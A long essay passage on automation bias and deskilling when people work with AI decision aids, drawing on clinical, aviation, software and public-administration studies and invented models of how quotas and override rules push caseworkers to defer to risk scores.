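The simplest remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This makes them look at the evidence at least once. It also gives the office both answers for every case, so it can calculate catch and spoil rates once it knows the outcomes. Working in this order need not lose the benefits of AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues that *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

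However, judging first does not protect people from the machine's errors once they see its answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but they still abandoned a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who judged first still became less accurate when the AI did.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that when a clinician types a diagnosis into a language model, the model's later output can include that diagnosis as though the model had reached it independently. A doctor could then mistake her own diagnosis for a second opinion, so she should record her view where the model cannot read it.

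Making people think before they accept advice also takes effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that the second group is already more prone to overreliance. In an office with daily quotas, staff might soon enter any answer just to reach the next screen.

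Another remedy is to plant errors, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. This gives people a reason to keep looking even when the real system rarely fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tried a version of this in training for a simulated process plant. People who had experienced a few failures of the diagnostic aid later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail, but their checks were still incomplete.

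Planting false scores in the caseworker's office would measure the catch rate directly, but only roughly for any one person. A caseworker who catches 12 out of 20 could easily have a true rate of 40% or 80%. Somebody would also have to withdraw each false score before it affected a family, and every planted case would take time from a real one.

A display of uncertainty could help people decide which cases to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomised trial of a display that gives physicians a reminder of the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The reminder alone seems unlikely to do much, since Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and followed it anyway. The colours are more promising because they would let doctors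 spend their time on the doubtful cases. But a signal that showed high confidence in a wrong answer would discourage a doctor from checking it, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable uncertainty is harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems.

Explanations carry the same risk. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, an AI cited sources and physicians judged whether each source supported its answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported the AI. Convincing citations also helped physicians accept good advice. When the physician had been wrong and the AI was right, physicians switched 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one. On these questions, apparently supportive citations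 accompanied 93 corrections and 15 losses of a right answer, but that balance would worsen if the AI were wrong more often.

Image-based explanations did not protect the 457 clinicians from a biased AI either. An explanation is more likely to expose a mistake if it contains a claim the reader can check against other evidence. If the county's software gave "no medical concerns on file" as its reason for a low score, a caseworker who had seen the doctor's note about bruises would know that the software had missed it. If the reason were only that the family resembled other low-risk families, she could not check it against the note.

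## How skill is lost, or never learned

A caseworker can check the software's reason for a low score against a doctor's note only if she understands the note. She may have understood such notes once and forgotten, or she may have joined after the software arrived and never learned. The whole office can also lose this knowledge, once nobody there can read such notes or teach recruits to read them. Someone who has forgotten may only need practice, someone who never learned needs a teacher, and an office with no teacher left has to find one elsewhere.

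### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence that trained people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

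Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after the AI arrived. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

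The patients may have changed more than the doctors did. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people off their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The adjustment covers age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking.

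The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period, though chance could explain that difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI has already weakened. They could be right, but if the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would also lower detection rates both with and without AI.

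The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues concede that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to come down by themselves.

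The speed of the decline is another reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. To rule out ordinary change over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months, but that also makes a loss of skill less likely. A lapse of attention fits better, because a doctor who is used to a marker on the screen may search less hard on a day when no marker will come. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The difference matters to a hospital because attention might return within a week of switching the AI off, while lost skill would not.

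Follow-up work has not settled the question. Replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly cautions that factors other than AI may explain the result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, takes that study as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such systems keep learning.

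### What pilots kept and what they lost

Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who followed the automation more actively seemed to retain these mental skills better.

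This partly reverses what Bainbridge expected, since she worried about fine manual timing in particular. The matter isn't settled, because Budzyń and his co-authors cite another study of pilots as evidence that heavy automation had weakened their manual skills. A small simulator study of working pilots also can't show how good each of them used to be. Still, the result is worrying for offices, because a caseworker's skill is nearly all of the kind that the pilots found hard. She has to work out a family's situation from scattered facts and notice when one of them is wrong.

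### Developers who learned with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on people learning a new skill. 52 software developers learned a programming library that was new to them, and were randomly assigned to work with or without access to an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without it. According to Anthropic, an AI company that sells such assistants, developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI group finished the coding task in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

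Some later papers understate the result by calling it a 17% reduction. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score.

Developers who handed the whole task to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to work that way and may have been less interested in the library to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also treats the comparison between styles of use as only descriptive, and the AI's average effect as causal because developers were assigned the AI at random. The experiment covers a single short task, and a developer who used the library every week for a year might well catch up.

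*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials, which found effects in both directions. Bastani and colleagues tested different versions of GPT-4 for maths practice with about a thousand high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those who used a plain version scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had asked for finished text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant.

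The most likely explanation is that people learn from the parts of a task they do themselves, with or without AI. Fan treats this as a strong but unproven candidate, because the trials randomised the tool or the kind of help but never how much thinking each person did. Fan also says nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

A manager who looks only at finished work could miss the loss entirely. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's scores while they used AI overestimated how they did on their own afterwards. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. (Weaker solvers may simply have asked more often.)

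### An accounting firm without its software

An organisation can lose a skill without any of its members noticing. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had for years relied on software to account for fixed assets, including the depreciation of equipment. When the firm stopped using the software, staff found that they no longer understood this work, though they had been responsible for it all along.

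Rinta-Kahila and colleagues trace this loss of skill to complacency among staff and in the firm as a whole. As people relied on the software, they paid less attention to their work, did less to maintain their knowledge and checked the results less. Each of these made them more dependent on the software. The accounts still got done, so nothing forced staff or managers to notice. The case study covers only one firm, was pieced together afterwards and included no test of what the accountants could do before the software arrived. It shows how such a loss can happen, but provides little evidence of how often it does.

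In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) observed a similar process as it happened. They spent a year with 42 cancer specialists, physicists and other staff at a hospital system that had begun to plan radiation treatment with AI. Planning became 15% faster and the usual measures of plan quality improved. After a few months, some clinicians said that they approved plans too quickly or accepted suggestions they couldn't explain. "My intuition is rusting," one said. These are the clinicians' own accounts, and a person can feel rusty without doing worse, but the hospital's figures would not have shown whether their skill had declined.

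Knowledge can also stop passing between colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and system design. This could be a better use of seniors' time, and knowledge specific to the firm is still passed on. But seniors often learn what a junior has misunderstood from the junior's basic questions.

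### A simple model of skill and practice

A small model shows how these losses could feed a rule against overrides. Let skill run from 0 to 1, and let practice be the share of cases that a person works through herself. Each year she forgets a fraction *d* of her skill, and practice closes part of the gap between her present skill and full skill, at a rate *g*:

next skill = (1 − d) × skill + g × practice × (1 − skill)

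Skill stops changing when a year's forgetting equals a year's learning, which happens at:

steady skill = g × practice / (d + g × practice)

Take *d* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.3, which are invented numbers. A caseworker who reads every file settles at a skill of 0.75. If she reads one file in ten, she sinks towards 0.23. Suppose also that her catch rate is 0.8 times her skill and that she still spoils 4% of the software's right answers. The override formula then gives these error rates:

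| Share of files she works through | Skill | Catch rate | Final error, ordinary reports (software wrong on 5%) | Final error, unfamiliar reports (software wrong on 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 60% | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Three in ten | 0.47 | 38% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| One in ten | 0.23 | 18% | 7.9% | 19.5% |
| Always follows the software | – | – | 5.0% | 20.0% |

The decline is slow. Five years after she starts reading one file in ten, the caseworker's skill is still 0.49. A recruit who started at the same time with no skill, and who also works through one file in ten, has reached only 0.12. Her skill is falling towards 0.23, and his is rising towards the same level. An office can therefore rely for years on what its veterans learned before the software arrived, and its average skill won't show how little the recruits know.

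If staff work through one file in ten and have settled at the lower skill level, a manager who compares their overrides with outcomes will find that the overrides raise the error rate on ordinary reports from 5% to 7.9% and barely help on unfamiliar ones. He would sensibly conclude that he should ban overrides. Had the same staff stayed in practice, their results on unfamiliar reports would have given him a good reason to leave them some discretion. Overrides by practised staff start to help once the software's error rate passes 6.25%, but losing skill raises that threshold to about 18%.

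The ban then takes away what practice the staff still had, and their skill gradually declines towards zero. If a later manager lifts the ban as an experiment, the staff will do worse than the software, and he will conclude that his predecessor was right. Both managers read their figures correctly, but they compared the software with the staff they had, when the useful comparison was with staff who had kept in practice.

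Among other simplifications, the model treats skill as one quantity, though the pilots lost some abilities and kept others. It also holds the spoil rate fixed, but people who defer more override less, so they would spoil fewer right answers as well as catch fewer wrong ones. The error rates in the lower rows would then be closer to the software's own. The overrides would look less harmful, but people would still catch fewer errors on unfamiliar reports.

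Published models cover parts of this loop. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew a diagram of causes that feed back on one another. Fan cites recent economic models by Ide, by Garicano and Rayo, and by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which automating entry-level tasks removes the work through which juniors learn unwritten skills. Fan also cites early studies which found that firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors. As Fan describes them, the economic models concern who gets trained. The manager's ban adds a further link, because it stops staff from regaining skills they might otherwise have recovered.

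### Moral deskilling

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applied the idea of deskilling to moral judgment in war. Like Aristotle, she holds that people acquire virtues by practice. An honest person has told the truth in many situations and learned whom to tell, when and how. Virtue requires this kind of moral skill, but the skill doesn't guarantee virtue, because someone can know the right thing to do and not do it. Weapons and software that choose targets would take over the decisions soldiers practise on, so soldiers would lose the skill or never gain it.

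Vallor thinks that giving a human supervisor a veto does not solve the problem. The supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to decide, or dozens of drones to watch. Even with enough time, he would need expertise in the decision he is reviewing, which people gain by making such decisions repeatedly and learning how they turned out. She imagines a system that defends government networks and asks a human supervisor to approve each counter-attack. If people no longer decide on counter-attacks themselves, it is hard to see how the supervisor would have learned to recognise a proportionate one.

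Vallor means her argument to hold even if machines make better ethical choices than soldiers do. She argues that moral skill is valuable in itself, and that soldiers' virtue is what lets a society recognise them as professionals instead of hired killers. She accepts that fewer civilian deaths would have to count in the assessment, but says other things count too. This is the weaker half of her case, because few people would accept more civilian deaths so that soldiers could keep up their judgment. The point about supervisors is harder to answer, since it applies to any machine that is sometimes wrong.

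In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) objects that Vallor has to treat military virtue as a distinct kind that people can learn only in war. He finds this implausible because the average soldier sees too little combat to form a habit from it, and because civilians would then be unable to judge their own army. His example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Vallor admires Thompson too, but Hovd points to what formed him before the war, including the boy scouts, his church and a family that denounced racism. A person with that background could bring the same moral sense to supervising a machine.

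Hovd is convincing about massacres, which a decent person recognises on sight. Thompson, flying over the village, could see what was happening, but a supervisor with a list of targets on a screen has to notice that something is wrong before his upbringing can help him. Everybody in the county office knows that children should be safe, but they need experience of visits to judge when a child's safety justifies the distress a visit causes.

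Hovd thinks the loss of skill is more likely in institutions. He compares it to a change in the rules of basketball, which can make a good player less effective even though he has forgotten nothing. Drones reduced the money, crew and political risk involved in air strikes, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Officials defended the strikes by arguing that nothing about the technology itself broke the laws of war. Hovd thinks this defence left out the scale of the strikes, and therefore the burden on civilians who lived under constant watch from the air. An individual operator might not see that scale, so Hovd expects the loss more among military leaders than among operators.

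This stretches the word "deskilling", but it identifies a problem that Vallor's account could miss. Caseworkers might judge each family well while nobody asks whether the county should be visiting four times as many families as before. More practice for caseworkers would not help with that. Someone senior would have to see the totals and have the job of questioning them.

Vallor and Hovd both argue from concepts and examples, and neither measured people's moral judgment before and after automation. Vallor herself calls it an empirical question whether a given technology deskills anyone. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, argues that the worry rests on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, considers the threat tangible, predicting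 that successful operations would teach soldiers to trust the weapon and to treat killing as routine.

### Whether skills shift upward

A more optimistic view is that people lose the skills they no longer need and gain better ones. Vallor accepts that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. Van de Sande and colleagues apply the idea to the Polish doctors. When a machine reliably points out growths, an endoscopist can concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel wall and on deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and compare it with what happened after calculators and autopilot were introduced. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), engineers described a shift from writing code to supervising what the AI wrote, and some said they now understood new concepts better.

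Skills do shift in this way, but supervising often depends on the skill that people have stopped practising. Shen and Tamkin found their widest gap on debugging, and an engineer who supervises AI-written code needs to see why code fails. The new skills may also belong to different people. Hovd notes that Braverman expected industry as a whole to use more and more knowledge while most workers held less of it and engineers and managers held the rest. In the county's case, knowledge of which families are at risk might move to the vendor's analysts, who aren't at the desk when a strange report comes in.

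Van de Sande and colleagues accept part of this. They think reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution doesn't preserve the skills that people need if the machine is switched off, degraded or misleading. So an office has to decide which skills those are. The caseworkers can safely forget how to add up risk points by hand, for example, but somebody should still be able to read the doctor's note.

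### Practice without the machine

The obvious remedy is to have people do some of the work unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods with the AI switched off, in real work or simulation, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The records are useful even if the unaided work doesn't preserve skill, because a hospital that measures only assisted work can't detect a decline in what doctors can do alone.

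The Polish study casts doubt on this remedy. Its doctors did nearly half of the examinations in the later period without AI, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. Either alternating between days with and without AI did not protect their skill, or the fall had little to do with skill. If the cause was inattention, making doctors search properly on days without AI would help more than adding more of those days.

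In the invented model, the first hours of practice restore the most skill. Going from one unaided file in ten to three in ten restores almost half of what was lost, and going from three to ten restores the rest. The caseworker could get this practice without leaving any family to an unaided decision if she recorded her own view of those files before the score appeared. This would take up the reading time that the county bought the software to save.

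Recruits need feedback as well as files to practise on. Fan describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which students who got only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than students who got direct feedback. Taking the machine away from novices without giving them feedback would probably fail in the same way. It might be better to let recruits decide and have the machine comment on their decisions. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, participants practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. Vallor suggests similar software for soldiers, which would show them what matters morally on a battlefield and give feedback on their decisions instead of deciding for them.

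Simulators let people practise handling rare events safely. Vallor doubts that they can teach virtue, because a simulated decision lacks the gravity of a real one. This objection is weaker when the skill is recognising patterns, and a county could build a cheap simulator from closed files. The caseworker would read an old report without its score, decide whether to order a visit and then learn what investigators found. The county could include many more unusual cases than she would see in a normal month. But it could only use reports whose outcome someone later established, and those mostly involve families that were visited.

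Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that militaries should train judgment and character directly, so that people can use systems whose workings they can't inspect. In their view, no rulebook can capture what a good officer notices in a situation. If so, officers have to learn it from cases, and a military that cuts staff because software does the work also cuts the posts where officers would meet those cases.

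Aviation has gone furthest in turning practice into official advice. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, on ordinary flights as well as in training. Airlines don't have to follow the alert, and it concentrates on flying by hand, which the pilots in Casner's simulator still did fairly well. They were worse at knowing where they were without the map, and pilots don't practise that when they fly by hand with the map in view. A county that copied the idea would need to hide both the score and the software's summary of the family, because a caseworker who reads the summary first is already working from facts the software selected.

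## How workplace procedure makes disagreement costly

Practising with the score hidden takes time, and an office that bought software to save time may have none to spare. In the invented county, accepting the score can become the default without anyone ordering it, through a few procedures that were each introduced for a sensible reason.

In a county child welfare office that uses software to score risk, the vendor asks for a written reason for every override so that it can find faults in the software. After a caseworker dismisses a high score and the child comes to harm, the head of the office decides that a supervisor must also sign every override. The software records how long each case takes. Most cases are quick acceptances, so the average is short, and the finance department uses it to set next year's quota and the number of posts. The county then employs too few people to treat the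 score as advice, though officially it still is.

Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) predicts a similar drift in British asylum cases. From 2027, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to use software that estimates young asylum seekers' ages from their faces. Home Office guidance says the software will only advise staff for now. Human Rights Watch argues that such tools often become authoritative as they spread, and cites the London police's facial recognition, which grew from a trial into routine surveillance over a decade. But the police example shows only that the tool spread, and a tool can spread without its users losing the freedom to disagree with it.

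### Reasons, signatures and override rates

A written reason makes the caseworker think and gives the family something to dispute. But when only caseworkers who disagree with the software have to write one, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. The vendor also hears only about the mistakes that staff notice. If the software can't read doctors' notes and nobody opens them, none of the written reasons will mention them.

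When staff need a supervisor's signature to override a score, the supervisor sees only the disagreements. She does not sign acceptances, including the one that closed the report about unexplained bruises. If she signs an override and it goes badly, her name is on it, along with any legal blame, whereas if she refuses, she can cite the score in her defence. Still, a signature requirement does not always stop people from disagreeing. The Allegheny County screeners needed a supervisor's signature to drop a "mandatory" call, and they dropped about a third of these calls.

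Monitoring can push override rates down even when nobody sets a target. Suppose five caseworkers override 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10% of the software's scores. The average is 4%, so the manager asks the fifth to explain herself, and the next month she overrides 4% too. The average is now 2.8%, and three people are above it. If everyone above the average keeps coming down to it, the whole office ends up near 1%, although the software is no more accurate. The manager never questions the caseworker who started at 1%, who may override so few scores because she isn't reading her files.

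### A quota of 45 cases

Suppose a caseworker has 480 minutes a day to meet a quota of 45 cases. Accepting a score takes 10 minutes, including a skim of the file. Overriding it takes 30, because she has to read the whole file, write a justification and get it signed.

If she accepts every score, she needs 450 minutes and has 30 left. Each override takes 20 minutes longer than an acceptance, so she has time for one and a half a day, or about 3.3% of her cases. In general:

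highest override share = (minutes available per case − minutes to accept) / (minutes to override − minutes to accept)

The software's error rate does not appear in this formula. Whether the software is wrong on 1% of reports or 20%, she can override at most 3.3%. Small changes in the quota matter a good deal, as these figures for a county with 450 reports a day show:

| Cases per caseworker per day | Minutes per case | Highest override share | Caseworkers needed |
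|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10.0 | 0% | 9.4 |
| 45 | 10.7 | 3.3% | 10.0 |
| 40 | 12.0 | 10% | 11.3 |
| 30 | 16.0 | 30% | 15.0 |

A finance officer who saw that cases took 10.7 minutes on average would budget for ten caseworkers. This would fix the number of overrides until the next budget, though he would not think of it as a decision about overrides. If an update then made the software worse, staff who noticed could do little about it.

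The cap's effect depends on the type of report. The practised caseworker from earlier, who catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 4% of its right answers, would want to override 6.8% of ordinary reports and 15.2% of unfamiliar ones. If she dropped overrides at random to meet the 3.3% cap, her error rate on ordinary reports would fall slightly, from 5.8% to 5.4%, because her overrides there introduce more errors than they correct. On unfamiliar reports, it would rise from 11.2% to 18.1%.

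In practice she would not even reach the cap, because she has to read a file before she knows whether to override. Say that reading takes 20 of the 30 minutes, and that a full reading always reveals a mistake. A file that she reads in full and then accepts costs her 10 extra minutes, so her spare half hour covers about three such files a day. If the software is wrong on 5% of reports and she picks files at random, she will find a mistake roughly once every seven working days. Her override rate would be about 0.3%. If the software were wrong on 20% of reports, it would be about 1.1%. She could do better by choosing files that look suspicious, but the quota limits how much she can check, and so how often she has any reason to disagree. (Some soldiers reportedly had only seconds to review targets in Gaza, which leaves even less room for doubt.)

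### The Home Office's immigration tool

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest enforcement steps for people who may be liable to removal from the UK. It applies fixed rules to immigration records and does not use machine learning. Campaigners and lawyers obtained parts of its manuals through freedom of information requests. Privacy International, a London campaign group, describes their contents in a complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025).

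A caseworker can accept a recommendation without giving a reason. To reject it, she has to choose a reason from a menu, with an optional box for details, and update other records so that the tool doesn't suggest the same step again. When the tool is used to prepare people for removal, she has 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. For another use, the training material includes guidance to reverse an acceptance only if someone made a mistake, but no such guidance for rejections. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance.

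The burden on staff is mild. Choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds, far less than writing the signed justification required in the invented county. The time limits may differ only because accepted cases have to move on. According to the Home Office's manuals, the reasons are meant to help find problems in the rules and the data, which is a reasonable purpose. But because staff give a reason only when they reject a recommendation, the reasons can reveal only the problems staff caught.

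According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office replied that there were no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, that it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that nothing happens after an acceptance until someone enters the action in the main casework system. A manual quoted in Privacy International's complaint supports the Home Office on this last point, although Privacy International itself describes acceptance as leading to the action. When IPIC recommends that someone report to the authorities digitally, the caseworker who accepts still has to set this up herself, so accepting also takes some work, at least for that use.

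None of this shows how often caseworkers accept bad recommendations. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reasonably asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping them when they have backlogs and "punishing targets". The question can't be answered from the manuals, which explain only how the screen works. The Home Office could probably help answer it, since managers can already produce weekly and monthly reports of all activity in the tool.

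The legal position is also unsettled. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but he was deciding only whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. In August 2025 Privacy International asked him to decide whether the tool breaks data protection law. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* reports no decision.

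The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, reviewers could typically choose only between keeping the tag and moving the person to a handheld tracker, so a reviewer who thought someone needed no tracking had no obvious way to act on that view through the tool. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool saved effort. Privacy International disputes this, citing a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation in one person's case.

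### A forecast and an alleged target

Performance targets can deter people from disagreeing with a machine even when they don't have to write a justification or ask permission. Critics allege that this happens with nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses it for patients in nursing facilities. Many of them have Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public insurance for older people.

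The health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* attributes the claim to internal documents STAT had seen. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgment, because 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to an average, a coordinator with 100 such patients could allow 20 extra days in total, but would have to offset any more by shortening other patients' stays.

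Patients and the estates of others sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it had used the tool in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth Group replied in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews it individually. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, told Becker’s that the tool was not used to make coverage decisions and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

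By the company's account, approving care is the easy option and denying it takes an extra step, which is the opposite of the county's rule. But that account concerns who signs a denial. A target would affect an earlier decision, when a coordinator either approves more days or sends the case to a doctor, so both descriptions could be true.

The best evidence would be records of how naviHealth judged and paid its coordinators. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over such records dating back to November 2017. The judge did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage. She also cited a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's rate of denying such claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in July 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both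 in the same month, this finding cannot separate the tool's effect from naviHealth's, and a stricter reviewer could have denied more claims without any forecast.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, shows that the two sides were still arguing before trial about which defences UnitedHealth may use.

### Poland's profiles and Spain's risk scores

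From 2014, Polish job centres entered information about each unemployed person into a computer, which assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people with the third profile could get very little. The labour ministry regarded the profile as advice, and clerks were free to change it. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group. The foundation attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was objective.

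Clerks may also have disagreed in ways the figure didn't include. Much of the information came from an interview the clerk conducted, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could have recorded the answers differently. The computer would then have produced the profile she wanted, and the records would have shown her accepting it.

Poland abolished the system in 2019 because the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled the year before that parliament, not a minister, had to specify what personal data job centres could use for profiling. The low override rate was not the reason. If parliament had specified the data, Poland might have kept the system even though clerks hardly ever changed the profiles.

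In Spain, police who receive a report of domestic violence fill in a questionnaire, which a system called VioGén uses to calculate the risk that the woman will be attacked again. The risk level determines how much protection she gets. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases. Officials say the risk level is an aid and that officers should overrule it when the evidence calls for it.

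The police protocol let officers raise the level but not lower it. A cautious designer might well choose this rule, since a level that is too low can lead to a death. The 95% therefore includes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it. The remaining 5% or so is still several times the Polish rate, so officers were not simply accepting every score.

A judicial review of 98 killings of women found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk, the *New York Times* reported in 2024. The review cannot settle whether officers deferred too much, because it covered only women who had been killed and left out women rated low risk who came to no further harm. It also doesn't establish how often an officer had evidence of greater danger and accepted the score anyway. VioGén is still in use, and the interior ministry introduced a new version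 in 2025 that dropped the lowest risk level.

### Why the override rate proves so little

It is tempting to read 0.58% as proof that the Polish clerks had given up thinking. But if the profiles had been nearly always right, good clerks would have changed very few of them. The override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = (machine error × catch rate) + ((1 − machine error) × spoil rate)

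Two invented offices can therefore have the same override rate and very different staff:

| | Software wrong on | Catch rate | Spoil rate | Override rate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful office | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Deferential office | 20% | 4% | 0.25% | 1% | 19.4% |

In the careful office 90% of overrides are right, and in the deferential office 80% are, so an auditor who checked only the overrides would think both sets of staff seem to disagree for good reasons. The difference lies in the cases where staff accepted the machine's judgment. If the auditor reread 100 of these from each office, they would expect to find about 19 errors in the deferential office and probably none in the careful one.

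A high override rate does not prove that staff are vigilant, either. The bail judges often overrode their algorithm, and most of them did worse than it would have.

To tell good judgment from deference, an office has to know when the system was wrong. It can have someone reread a random sample of cases without seeing the score or the original decision, because a reader who sees the score may defer to it too. When errors are rare, the sample has to be large. If 300 randomly chosen accepted cases contain no errors, the true error rate among accepted cases is probably below 1%. Rereading 300 files at 20 minutes each takes one person about two and a half weeks.

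An easier test is whether staff override the software more often after an update makes it worse. If they don't, they are probably not checking much, or have no time to. Planted errors give a more direct measure of how much they check.

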